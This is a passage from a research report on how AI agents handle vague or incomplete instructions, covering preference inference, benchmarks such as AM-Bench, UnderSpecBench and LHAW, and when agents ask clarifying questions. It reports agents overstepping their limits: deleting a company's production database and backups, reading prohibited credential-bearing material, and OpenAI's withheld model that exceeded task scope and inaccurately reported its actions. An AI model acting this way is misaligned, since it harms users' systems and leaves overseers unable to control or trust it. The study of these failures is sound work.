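An agent cannot get around the limit just by watching a person to learn what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to determine this. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which records how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour, including all her mistakes. Her behaviour is then $\pi = p(R)$, and the agent sees only $\pi$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the equation true.

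Suppose a woman deletes an interview and spends the afternoon restoring it from a backup. Several explanations fit her actions equally well. Most people would conclude that she wanted to keep the interview and deleted it by mistake. But she could also have wanted to delete the file and then restore it, and planned this perfectly. She could have no preferences and act out of fixed habit. She could even want the interview gone and always act against her own wishes.

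Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The strange explanations require little more than a record of the behaviour, while a realistic one must also specify how forgetful the woman is, which biases she has and how strong they are. Reversing both her wants and her planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can fit any behaviour. They conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, and support this with evidence about human bias.

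People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others value and how they err, and that an AI system would need these "normative assumptions" too. They hope a few such assumptions would let a system learn the rest from data.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument in a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Even with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations, he argues, finding out what she wants would still be an unsolved problem. A model trained to predict her more and more accurately would eventually copy her perfectly, mistakes included. To do better than she does, a system has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and it can't learn that by predicting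 her more accurately.

Christiano's problem would remain even without the ceiling on guessing. His table would show how the woman reacts to every possible list of files, so an agent with the table could check whether she would object to losing the interviews. It could also tell the groups of sixty, thirty and ten people apart. But if she approved a one-line summary and objected to the full list, the agent would still have to decide which reaction to respect.

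Rough assumptions about human error are often enough for ordinary tasks. Christiano accepts that inferring goals works in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it works for designing a city or running a company. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that infers goals even from actions that fail. The researchers supplied the assumption about error themselves, namely that people plan a little, act and then plan again, so the result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Language models' training data also includes many descriptions of people forgetting things and changing their minds. An agent can tell that the woman wanted the file she restored without a full theory of human irrationality, but it would need a more complete theory to design her organisation's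 retention policy better than she could.

### What instructions leave to custom

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goals that designers give AI systems to contracts. A complete contract would say what the agent earns for every action in every circumstance. People can't foresee every circumstance, and writing down even those they can foresee costs too much. They leave out other terms because a court could not verify them, or because they expect to know more later. Even a seemingly complete agreement, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, does not say what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. The 2018 paper was about reward functions, but *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, where a typed request has even more gaps than a contract.

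Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill many of them. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example, a robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A person paid by the box walks around the vase because she knows that her agreement has implied terms and that she would lose money or reputation if she broke it. The robot had no access to such customs. Today's language models have learned many of them from text, which supports the view that more capable models close the gap between what users say and what they want.

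However, an implied term is something that a reasonable outsider would expect. Such an outsider might expect the agent to spare recordings that a project still needs, but nobody would infer from "delete" that the user wanted an archive, as ten people did. Custom also depends on the setting, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield show by varying their story. If the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, the vase hardly matters, unless the patients consider it sacred. An agent that knows both customs still has to find out which one applies.

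When almost everyone wants the same thing, the limit on guessing barely matters. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) points out that when one answer to a factual question is far likelier than the rest, little uncertainty remains and guessing that answer is usually right. If 98 of the hundred people wanted every expired recording deleted and one person wanted each of the two alternatives, only 0.16 bits of uncertainty would remain, and the agent would be wrong 2% of the time if it guessed deletion.

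People may also accept any of several answers. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants which of three responses to a prompt they would accept. They accepted two responses on 140 occasions, all three on 85 and just one on 90. Mguni and colleagues' formula assumes that no answer serves two tasks well. These results suggest that the assumption is often false for written replies, though an action such as deleting a file leaves less room for compromise.

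### Wants that form during the choice

In the cases so far, the person had a goal, even if the agent could not see it. But psychologists have found that people often form their preferences while answering a question about them. *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 paper by Paul Slovic, reviewed experiments in which two equivalent ways of asking produced opposite answers.

In one experiment, gamblers on the floor of a Las Vegas casino compared two bets, each worth nine chips on average. The safer bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing five. People chose each about equally often, but when asked to name a selling price, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet asked more for the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning,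 while naming a price draws it to the size of the prize.

The pattern also appears outside gambling. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. A model would therefore learn different preferences depending on which way it asked, and neither answer is clearly what the person really wanted.

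Slovic notes that this happens mainly with choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Economists eventually made the gambling reversals disappear in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Familiar choices can be stable from the start. In a snack experiment in *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), most participants answered consistently across ten repetitions. Nine of them preferred fruit snacks to a 3 Musketeers bar and the bar to M&M's, while six had the reverse order. A model could learn these preferences, but it would have to learn them separately for each person because they differed.

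Someone clearing out storage for the first time may be more like the gamblers. Conditional entropy does not describe the agent's problem with her, because she has no settled $g$ for the agent to be uncertain about. How the agent presents the options will partly determine what she comes to want. Slovic discusses the same difficulty for doctors who explain treatments to patients. He reports one view that doctors should help to shape patients' preferences consciously and without dominating them.

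### What a longer memory adds

If the user already has a preference, the obvious remedy is to give the model more context, such as a record of the user's past choices. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated the value of doing this. They used votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, to build a statistical model of how users' tastes differ on things like length, tables and accuracy. Then they simulated a service that picks the best of ten models' answers to each prompt.

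Choosing a model by the prompt alone beat always using the best single model 54% of the time. Choosing by both the prompt and the user's tastes won 65% of the time, even though the chosen models had lower benchmark scores on average. Learning those tastes from 40 simulated choices closed 58% of the gap in user satisfaction between the two methods. Writing the user's tastes into the best single model's prompt worked about as well as choosing among ten models. These results are predicted from votes cast in 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. They also concern tastes that recur across requests. An agent could not learn from forty choices between long and short answers that a particular interview belongs to unfinished work.

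Language models do not yet make much use of such records. In *APeB* (2026), models had to pick the item a user would choose from a list of candidates. Adding six records from the user's history raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 23.8% to 24.7% and DeepSeek R1's from 22.2% to 23.7%. A recommendation system trained for the task gained substantially from history, so the records did contain useful information. How much history helps also depends on the request, so *IntPro* (2026) has the model decide each time whether to consult it.

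*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that when people's preferences differ, even infinitely many observed choices may not identify the option that benefits the group most on average. Adding data on how long each person took to choose can solve this, but the system then has to time people's decisions as well as record them.

Every such improvement requires the user to give up some privacy. *MemBubble* (2026) builds a memory by instructing a model to extract the user's occupation, education, location, identity, possessions and relationships, along with traits the user never stated but that the conversation supports. Other people can lose privacy too. An agent trying to find out which interviews still matter might open the recordings, but the people recorded agreed to talk to a researcher and may not know about the agent.

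A model's memory of a user's preferences also has to be kept up to date. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) explains that it is impractical for a model to read a long history in full, and that reading the wrong parts makes its answers worse. Most systems look for passages similar in meaning to the request, which works poorly once preferences have changed, because an outdated preference can resemble the request as closely as a current one. If the woman told the agent in March to keep every interview from a project that ended in June, someone has to update its memory before she next asks it to free up space.

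## What agents do when they have to guess

When neither a request nor its context makes clear what the user wants, an agent can ask, stop, or guess and carry on. In three sets of tests from 2026, agents often guessed. Many of them produced finished work that differed from what the user wanted, which is harder to spot than an error message.

An agent can therefore complete a task as worded without doing what the user intended. In the invented example, deleting every expired recording matches what all hundred people said, but only sixty of them wanted that.

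### How researchers isolate the missing piece

An ordinary failure doesn't show whether the agent misread the request or lacked the skill to carry it out. To separate these causes, researchers run the same agents in the same environment with and without one piece of the instructions, and score both results against the complete instructions. The work is equally hard both times, so any drop in score comes from the missing piece.

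The tests differ in where researchers remove the information. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes only the instruction and leaves the files and tools alone. In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues also edit the tools' descriptions and replies so that an agent can't easily recover the removed fact elsewhere. Most of the missing requirements in AM-Bench are deliberately undiscoverable, so a low score doesn't mean that an agent failed to look in the right place.

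### Finished, but against the rules

AM-Bench has 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared directory, transcribing audio and compiling a sales report. Huang and colleagues ran the complete version and six damaged versions of each task with five models in four harnesses, three times each, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeds if it is both completed and compliant. It is completed if the agent produced the required result by the required steps, and compliant if the agent obeyed every restriction in the complete version, including any it never saw.

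| Version of the task | Completed | Compliant | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents mostly failed to complete the task when the goal or context was unclear. When the context was ambiguous, they succeeded far less often than with complete instructions, even though they used about 69% more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). When the instructions lacked a constraint, agents completed as many tasks as with complete instructions, but every completed run broke a constraint that Huang and colleagues had removed.

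The zero is weak evidence about the agents' judgement, because some of those restrictions were impossible to guess. In one task, the agent has to find three times for a meeting with a customer and draft the invitation. The complete instructions forbid it to open a "validation packet", and the description of the tool that fetches the packet warns that it exposes credentials and isn't needed. In the version with the missing constraint, both the ban and the warning are gone. The tool now offers the complete validation packet for the task, and the request tells the agent to use any validation material that appears useful, so an agent that opens the packet is following its instructions.

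The version with the ambiguous constraint is a fairer test. The request still forbids the agent from retrieving clearly secret material, but the tool's description presents the packet as necessary for the agent's final submission. Across all tasks of this kind, agents broke the restrictions in more than half of the runs they completed. A careful person might have hesitated in some of these cases, but the descriptions would have misled them in others.

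The low scores for missing goals need a different correction. In 31.8% of those runs the agent asked for the information it lacked, but nobody replied, so most of these runs counted as unfinished. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of a reply by giving each run with a question the average score the same model and harness achieved with complete instructions. On this estimate, success with a missing goal rises from 12.5% to 36.6%. With a missing constraint it rises only from zero to 3.2%, because agents asked in only 4.9% of those runs. An agent can tell when it has no goal, but it has no reason to ask about a restriction it has never heard of.

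Some runs also failed for reasons a user might not care about. A run counts as complete only if the agent takes certain steps and produces the right output, so an agent can write a correct file and still fail for skipping a tool call. When GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, about 64% of its runs with an ambiguous goal ended unfinished without breaking any restriction. On a slightly smaller set of the same tasks, the output itself failed its checks in only 22% of runs. A user who wanted only the file would probably have accepted some of the work counted as unfinished.

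Given the same ambiguous goal, an agent often picked the right reading on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Of the combinations of task, model and harness, 40% succeeded at least once in three attempts, but only 11% succeeded every time. With complete instructions, 85% succeeded at least once and 67% every time.

### Acting on the wrong system

In 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses rely on, was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to Ji and colleagues, the user meant the agent to stay in that environment, but the instruction did not enforce this limit. The agent acted on the live system instead and deleted the company's production database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses.

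Ji and colleagues built their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, around mistakes of this kind. It has 69 routine tasks from software operations, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They based each one on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. Each task comes with 32 instructions, for 2,208 prompts in all, which vary along three axes:

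- **Intent clarity** has four levels, from a fully stated action to one that the agent must infer.
- **Target certainty** also has four levels, from a uniquely named object to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several.
- **Blast radius** has two levels. The action affects either a contained development system or a shared one, where a mistake spreads and nobody can undo it.

A program compares the state of the system before and after each run and records whether the agent did the intended thing, touched the wrong object or went further than the task required. Ji and colleagues call the last two outcomes boundary violations. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4 in the same harness, then ran the first two again in their makers' own harnesses.

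The paper's abstract reports that agents violated a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but the results show that these percentages count only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, including those where the agent asked a question or stopped, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. Which agent looks worst depends on which runs are counted. DeepSeek V4 acted in 83% of its runs and violated a boundary in 46% of all its runs, the highest overall share. Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's harness acted in only 48% of its runs and violated a boundary in 33% overall, or 68% of the runs where it acted. The share of all runs is more useful for estimating how much damage to expect, while the share of runs where the agent acted is more useful for deciding whether to trust an action it has just taken.

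Agents did worst when the instruction was vague about the target. When it named the object exactly, 67.9% of their actions were safe, meaning they were correct and went no further than necessary. At the vaguest level, this fell to 8.6%, and three quarters of the actions affected a wrong object. Vague intent had a smaller effect, lowering the share of safe actions from 50.9% to 29.4%. If only one object fits the request, an agent can often work out what to do with it, but knowing that it should delete a branch doesn't help it choose between five similar ones.

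The agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake could do more damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared ones. A person who isn't sure which database to delete would normally be slower to act on the live one. Ji and colleagues tested only two levels of potential damage, and the instructions may not have made the danger very clear, but none of the five setups became much more cautious on shared systems.

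These rates don't predict how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because Ji and colleagues made most of the prompts vague and let the agents act without confirmation. Human approval would stop some of the mistakes, but perhaps not many. Anthropic reports that users of its Claude Code agent approve 93% of permission requests.

### Well-cited answers to a different question

A wrong guess does less immediate damage when the result is a report, but it can be harder to notice. Wen and colleagues had three junior researchers spend two weeks using DR Tulu, a deep research agent that searches the web and writes long answers with citations, in their own work. The researchers rewrote any query whose answer fell short. Of 203 rewritten queries, 176 added new information. Of these, 45% limited the scope, for example to a period or population, 37% added a technical term, and 33% added a preference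 about the answer. The sample contains only queries whose first answers fell short, so it shows what people leave out when a search goes wrong, but not how often that happens.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks. On one benchmark, the average score of Tongyi-DR, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when the questions lacked the scope and to 0.33 when they lacked all three kinds of detail. Under the same conditions, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with search tools fell from 0.61 to 0.47 and 0.22. The two lowest scores are partly due to the study's design, because the model that rewrote the questions was told to remove everything important.

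The quality of the citations did not change significantly when details were missing. In both cases, about half of the documents that DR Tulu cited supported its claims, as did about 70% of those that GPT-5.4 cited. Checking whether the sources supported the claims would therefore not have helped a reader notice that an agent had answered the wrong question.

One question asked about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that slows bleeding, after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The answer was reasonable but would have been of little use to a surgeon. In another question, Wen and colleagues removed the detail that the patients had moderate to severe eczema. DR Tulu covered moderate and severe cases anyway and kept its perfect score.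 We would expect this if more capable models close the gap, because most people asking that question share the missing detail.

Even with all three kinds of detail removed, the agents answered without mentioning the gap in 48% to 93% of cases, depending on the agent and the benchmark. When details were missing, a smaller share of their search terms came from the user's question, and in most comparisons a larger share came from neither the question nor the documents found so far. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were relying on what they had learned in training. Agents sometimes stated an assumption before answering, but in three of four conditions their performance then fell more than when they noticed nothing. This is probably because agents mainly notice the larger gaps, which are also the hardest to fill by guessing.

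### Why a wrong guess looks finished

Better execution can make wrong guesses more common among the results that users receive. Let $r$ be the chance that an agent picks the right reading and $e$ the chance that it carries out its chosen reading properly. A share $er$ of requests then ends well, a share $e(1-r)$ ends in a finished version of the wrong task, and a share $1-e$ fails visibly. Of all the failures, the share that look finished is

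$$\frac{e(1-r)}{1-er}$$

In the invented example, an agent that always deletes every expired recording picks the right reading for 60 of the hundred people ($r = 0.6$). If it completes the task half the time ($e = 0.5$), it satisfies 30 people, gives 20 a finished result they didn't want, and visibly fails the other 50. If it completes the task 95% of the time ($e = 0.95$), it satisfies 57, gives 38 an unwanted result, and visibly fails five. The more skilled agent satisfies more people, but the share of failures that look finished rises from 29% to 88%. It would have to pick the right reading 79% of the time to reduce the number of unwanted results to 20.

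Results from AM-Bench show that a finished product may not reveal whether an agent broke restrictions to make it. DeepSeek V4 Pro compiled a report from a website's access logs twelve times, six times with complete instructions and six with an ambiguous constraint. All twelve reports were byte-for-byte identical, even though in five of the runs the agent had read material that the complete instructions prohibited. Across the benchmark, removing a constraint also raised the completion rates of the two models that did best with complete instructions by about six or seven percentage points, and all their completed runs broke the restrictions.

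None of these experiments showed their results to users, so they don't measure how many people would have been misled. Users would notice some wrong guesses sooner than others. The surgeon would see at once that the answer was about lungs, but the owner of a deleted interview might not find out for months.

### A model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back and showed what the company considered high levels of deception. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within the authorised scope of a task and one of reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala,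 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The two faults are worse together, because a user who relies on the agent's own account may never learn that it overstepped.

In *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Kobie (2026) quotes Jain describing a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a model meets an obstacle. An agent that can't open a folder may give up, ask for access or look for another way in. Training that rewards finished tasks could encourage it to look for another way in, which is useful if the obstacle is a software fault but harmful if somebody locked the folder on purpose. The News International reports in *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) that the cancelled model was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help.

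The decision shows that a newer release can be worse at staying within its task, but one model is not enough to establish a trend. A model that goes beyond its authorised scope may also be breaking a stated limit, a fault that clearer instructions would not fix.

### Whether stronger models guess better

The models that did best with complete instructions did worst when the instructions were damaged. The table gives average success rates across the four harnesses in AM-Bench, with the six damaged versions combined.

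| Model | Complete instructions | Damaged instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.9% | 24.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% |

The two OpenAI models fall from first and second place to fourth and fifth when information is missing. The change in rank makes the drop look larger than it is, because they led DeepSeek V4 Flash by only one or two percentage points. Still, Sol and Flash perform almost equally well with full information, and Flash succeeds about eight points more often without it. Unanswered questions don't explain this, because the models stay in this order in Huang and colleagues' estimate of how much answers would have helped.

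Part of this result comes from the harness. In the NanoBot harness, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 30.6% of the runs with damaged instructions and Sol in 6.9%. In OpenClaw, Sol was ahead, at 24.3% to GLM-5.3's 21.2%. A ranking of models in one harness may therefore be a poor guide to their ranking in another.

Model size had no clear effect within the same family. Sol, the larger of the two GPT-5.6 models, did slightly better than Luna with damaged instructions. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than the smaller Flash, but Huang and colleagues limited each run to five minutes, and 17.5% of Pro's runs reached the limit unfinished, compared with 0.3% of Flash's. Without those runs, the two success rates would be nearly equal, at 23.6% for Pro and 24.9% for Flash.

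Wen and colleagues conclude that research agents that score higher on complete questions generally lose more points when details are missing. That pattern holds on one of their three benchmarks but is reversed on another, where GPT-5.4 had the highest score with complete questions and lost the least, while Tongyi-DR had the lowest and lost the most. Agents with higher scores also have more points to lose. On the benchmark that fits the pattern best, all three agents lost between 60% and 65% of their original scores.

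These experiments show that skill at a fully described task doesn't automatically carry over to a vaguely described one. They can't show whether the gap narrows from one generation of models to the next, because none of them tests successive releases of the same model in the same harness. Testing whether more capable models close the gap would also require separating the requirements an agent could discover from those it couldn't, as Pu and colleagues try to do in LHAW. AM-Bench mostly measures how agents handle requirements they couldn't discover. The experiments also leave out the newest models. Huang and colleagues, for example, did not run GPT-6 Astra on their tasks.

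## When a model should ask, and how well models ask

An agent that cannot tell which recordings the user wants to delete can ask, but then the user has to stop other work and reply. The interruption is worthwhile when a wrong guess would cost more on average. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, $L$ the cost of a wrong guess and $c$ the cost of the question. If the answer settles the matter, the agent should ask when

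$$p\,L > c$$

Suppose redoing the work takes 30 minutes and answering a question takes three. At a 40% chance of error, the question saves 12 minutes of rework on average, which leaves the user nine minutes better off. At a 5% chance, it saves only 1.5 minutes, so it isn't worth asking. Asking breaks even at a 10% chance of error.

The answer in the second case reverses when the stakes are high. If a wrong guess destroys interviews that would take 20 hours to record again, even a 5% chance of error means losing an hour on average. The agent should ask whenever the chance of error is above one in 400. The coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested did not adjust to the stakes in this way, since they acted almost as readily on shared systems as on contained ones.

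How much a mistake matters also depends on how easily the user can correct it. An email draft in the wrong tone may need only a one-line reply, so the agent can reasonably write it without asking first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an assistant that decides at every turn whether to ask or act. It lists several things the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. If the user can correct a finished result, it simulates those corrections too. It asks only if asking still looks better than acting after it accounts for the burden on the user.

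On household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also beat an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct an answer to a factual question, asking first often had no advantage, according to REVOIR.

### Skill or overconfidence

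A model that guesses better has a smaller $p$ and should ask less, but a model that overrates its guesses will also ask less. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort rose. That finding alone doesn't show whether the extra reasoning improved the models' guesses or only made the models more confident in them.

One can tell the two apart by checking how often the model is wrong when it doesn't ask. Suppose a model would guess wrong on 40 of 100 requests. It asks about 50, including 35 of those 40, so it makes five mistakes on the other 50, or 10%. Its successor asks about only 20. If the successor would guess wrong on just 15 requests and asks about 13 of them, it makes two mistakes on the other 80, or 2.5%, and the drop in questions reflects skill. If it would still guess wrong on 40 and asks about 18 of them, it makes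 22 mistakes on the other 80, or 27.5%, despite asking the same number of questions.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) ran a version of this check on instructions from real people. In their puzzle, a person sees a target pattern and tells an AI model which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place. The models asked for clarification on between 3.5% (GPT-4.1) and 16.7% (GPT-5) of instructions, with the newer GPT-5.5 in between. The researchers also had the models separately estimate how likely each piece was to be the right one. These estimates became less certain as instructions became vaguer, but the models usually placed a piece anyway, even when the estimates were least certain.

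The models failed in a different way when similar-looking pieces also fitted the description. Errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty barely changed. A model can't judge well whether to ask if it doesn't notice that its guess has become riskier. AM-Bench agents had a similar problem with restrictions they had never seen, and asked about them in only 4.9% of runs.

Users may not notice the mistake either. Poelitz and colleagues showed recorded turns of the game to 210 people, who judged whether the model had chosen the right piece. People who saw only the model's usual message accepted 78% of the wrong placements. The rate fell to 36% when the message described the piece precisely and expressed doubt on exactly the turns where the model was wrong. The researchers knew the answers, so they could add doubt on the right turns. When they used the model's own uncertainty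 to decide where to add it, people did not make better decisions.

### How much asking recovers

LHAW, the benchmark by Pu and colleagues, measures how much of a missing requirement agents can recover by asking. It takes complete tasks from three benchmarks, MCP-Atlas (software tool use), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real code). A language model splits each instruction into separate pieces of information and rates how badly the task would fail without each piece and how easily an agent could guess it. It then writes versions with one or two pieces missing.

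Agents attempt each version several times. A gap is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if only some succeed, and benign if all succeed. Pu and colleagues discard versions that have become valid tasks of their own, such as "Find me all users" when the original instruction specified users aged 18 to 34. This leaves 285 versions. When an agent asks a question, another language model that has the original instruction plays the user. It answers only questions about the missing pieces and otherwise tells the agent to use its judgement.

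The table gives the share of MCP-Atlas tasks that each model completed at least once in three attempts, first when it could not ask the user anything and then when it could.

| Model | One piece missing, no asking | One piece missing, asking allowed | Two pieces missing, no asking | Two pieces missing, asking allowed | Complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% | 100% |
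| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% | 93% |

The three perfect scores result from the task selection, which kept only tasks those three models could complete. With two pieces missing, Opus 4.5 succeeds on 38.7% of tasks without asking, and asking adds 41.9 points. All five models gain more from asking when two pieces are missing than when one is. The simulated user then has more to tell them, and a larger gap may also be easier to notice. In a separate test with Gemini 3 Flash, replacing a detail with vague words such as "the file" did more harm than deleting it, because agents often made confident assumptions about what the words meant.

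Asking helped less on the other two benchmarks. On TheAgentCompany, it raised the models' average success rate from 30% to 37%, compared with 66% when the instructions were complete. On SWE-Bench Pro, it raised the rate from 73% to 79%, compared with 91% for complete instructions.

The code repairs also show that a skilled model can be overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better at guessing than GPT-5.2, but it kept guessing on tasks where an answer would have helped. On the 31 versions with outcome-critical gaps, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 45% without asking, while GPT-5.2 succeeded on none. When the models could ask, Sonnet 4.5 reached 48% and GPT-5.2 reached 71%, although Sonnet 4.5 was much stronger with complete instructions (96% against 72%). Across all the code repairs, Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and GPT-5.2 in 81%.

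### Gain per question

Because questions take up the user's time, Pu and colleagues also report *gain per question*, the percentage points of success gained divided by the number of questions asked. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points over 300 runs. Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions (0.17 points per question) and GPT-5.2 asked about 480 (0.07), so a user would have had to answer about two and a half times as many questions with GPT-5.2 for the same improvement.

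A high gain per question isn't always a good sign, though. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest in the study, 0.24 on TheAgentCompany, but it asked in only 18% of runs and improved by 4.8 points. The measure also counts a message with three requests as one question. When a language model reviewed the agents' questions, such compound questions were the most common fault it found.

Agents can adjust how much they ask if they know how busy the user is. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting in a live session to help or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. In the first case, the model asked 266 questions and its average progress through the tasks rose by 25.6 points. In the second, it asked 124 and its progress rose by 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions therefore added 8.9 points, about half as much per question as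 the first 124.

If each question again takes three minutes, the extra questions would take the user about seven hours. A gain of 8.9 points over 300 runs means about 27 more completed tasks, so the user would spend about 16 minutes answering questions for each additional task completed. Asking saves time if redoing a failed task takes half an hour, but not if it takes ten minutes.

### When to ask

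The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) took 84 of LHAW's incomplete tasks and supplied the missing information at a set point in the work, without waiting for the agent to ask. The points were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way through, based on how many actions an agent needs with complete instructions.

On MCP-Atlas, agents that didn't know the goal succeeded on 40% of tasks. When they learned it 10% of the way through, they succeeded on 78%, almost matching the 80% they achieved with complete instructions. When they learned it 30% of the way through, they succeeded on only 50%, and learning it at 70% or later didn't help. Information about which file or data source to use lost its value more gradually. An agent with the wrong goal may have to discard all its work, while one with the wrong file can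 often reuse some of it.

The early deadline does not apply to every kind of task. In the code repairs, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still succeeded on 71% of tasks, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. According to the paper's abstract, any clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than none, but most of the detailed results don't support this. The clearest support comes from MCP-Atlas, where agents succeeded on 25% of tasks when they received information about files and data sources 90% of the way through, and on 33% when they never received it.

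Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide whether to ask, in 100 sessions each on tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Sonnet 4.5. On MCP-Atlas, that would be too late to supply a missing goal. On TheAgentCompany, however, supplying the goal even at the 10% point made no clear difference, so the delay may have done these agents little harm.

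In LHAW, the same three models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of runs on TheAgentCompany. The two studies used different selections of tasks and different setups, so how often a model asks is not fixed. Comparing an old model's rate with a new one's means little unless both work on the same tasks in the same harness.

Asking as early as possible isn't always best either, because an agent that hasn't opened any files may ask about something it could have looked up. Reading files changes nothing, so the agent can safely do it before asking.

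### Questions that users can answer

A well-timed question helps only if it gets the missing fact. In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a user asks for the amount of an "operating loss carryforward", but the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. One model asks, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong figure. A model trained to ask more useful questions asks which period the user means and answers correctly.

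Other questions fail because the user doesn't know the answer. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from 500 bug reports and had models ask about what was missing. They counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Only 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see or copy, such as an error log, while unanswerable ones were often about the program's inner workings, such as the order in which its components run.

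Allowing for this changes the value of a question. If $a$ is the chance that the user can answer, the agent should ask when

$$p\,a\,L > c$$

With $a = 0.37$, the question that saved 12 minutes of rework in the first example now saves 4.4, so it is barely worth the three minutes it takes. If the chance of error is 20%, the saving falls from six minutes to 2.2, so the agent should no longer ask.

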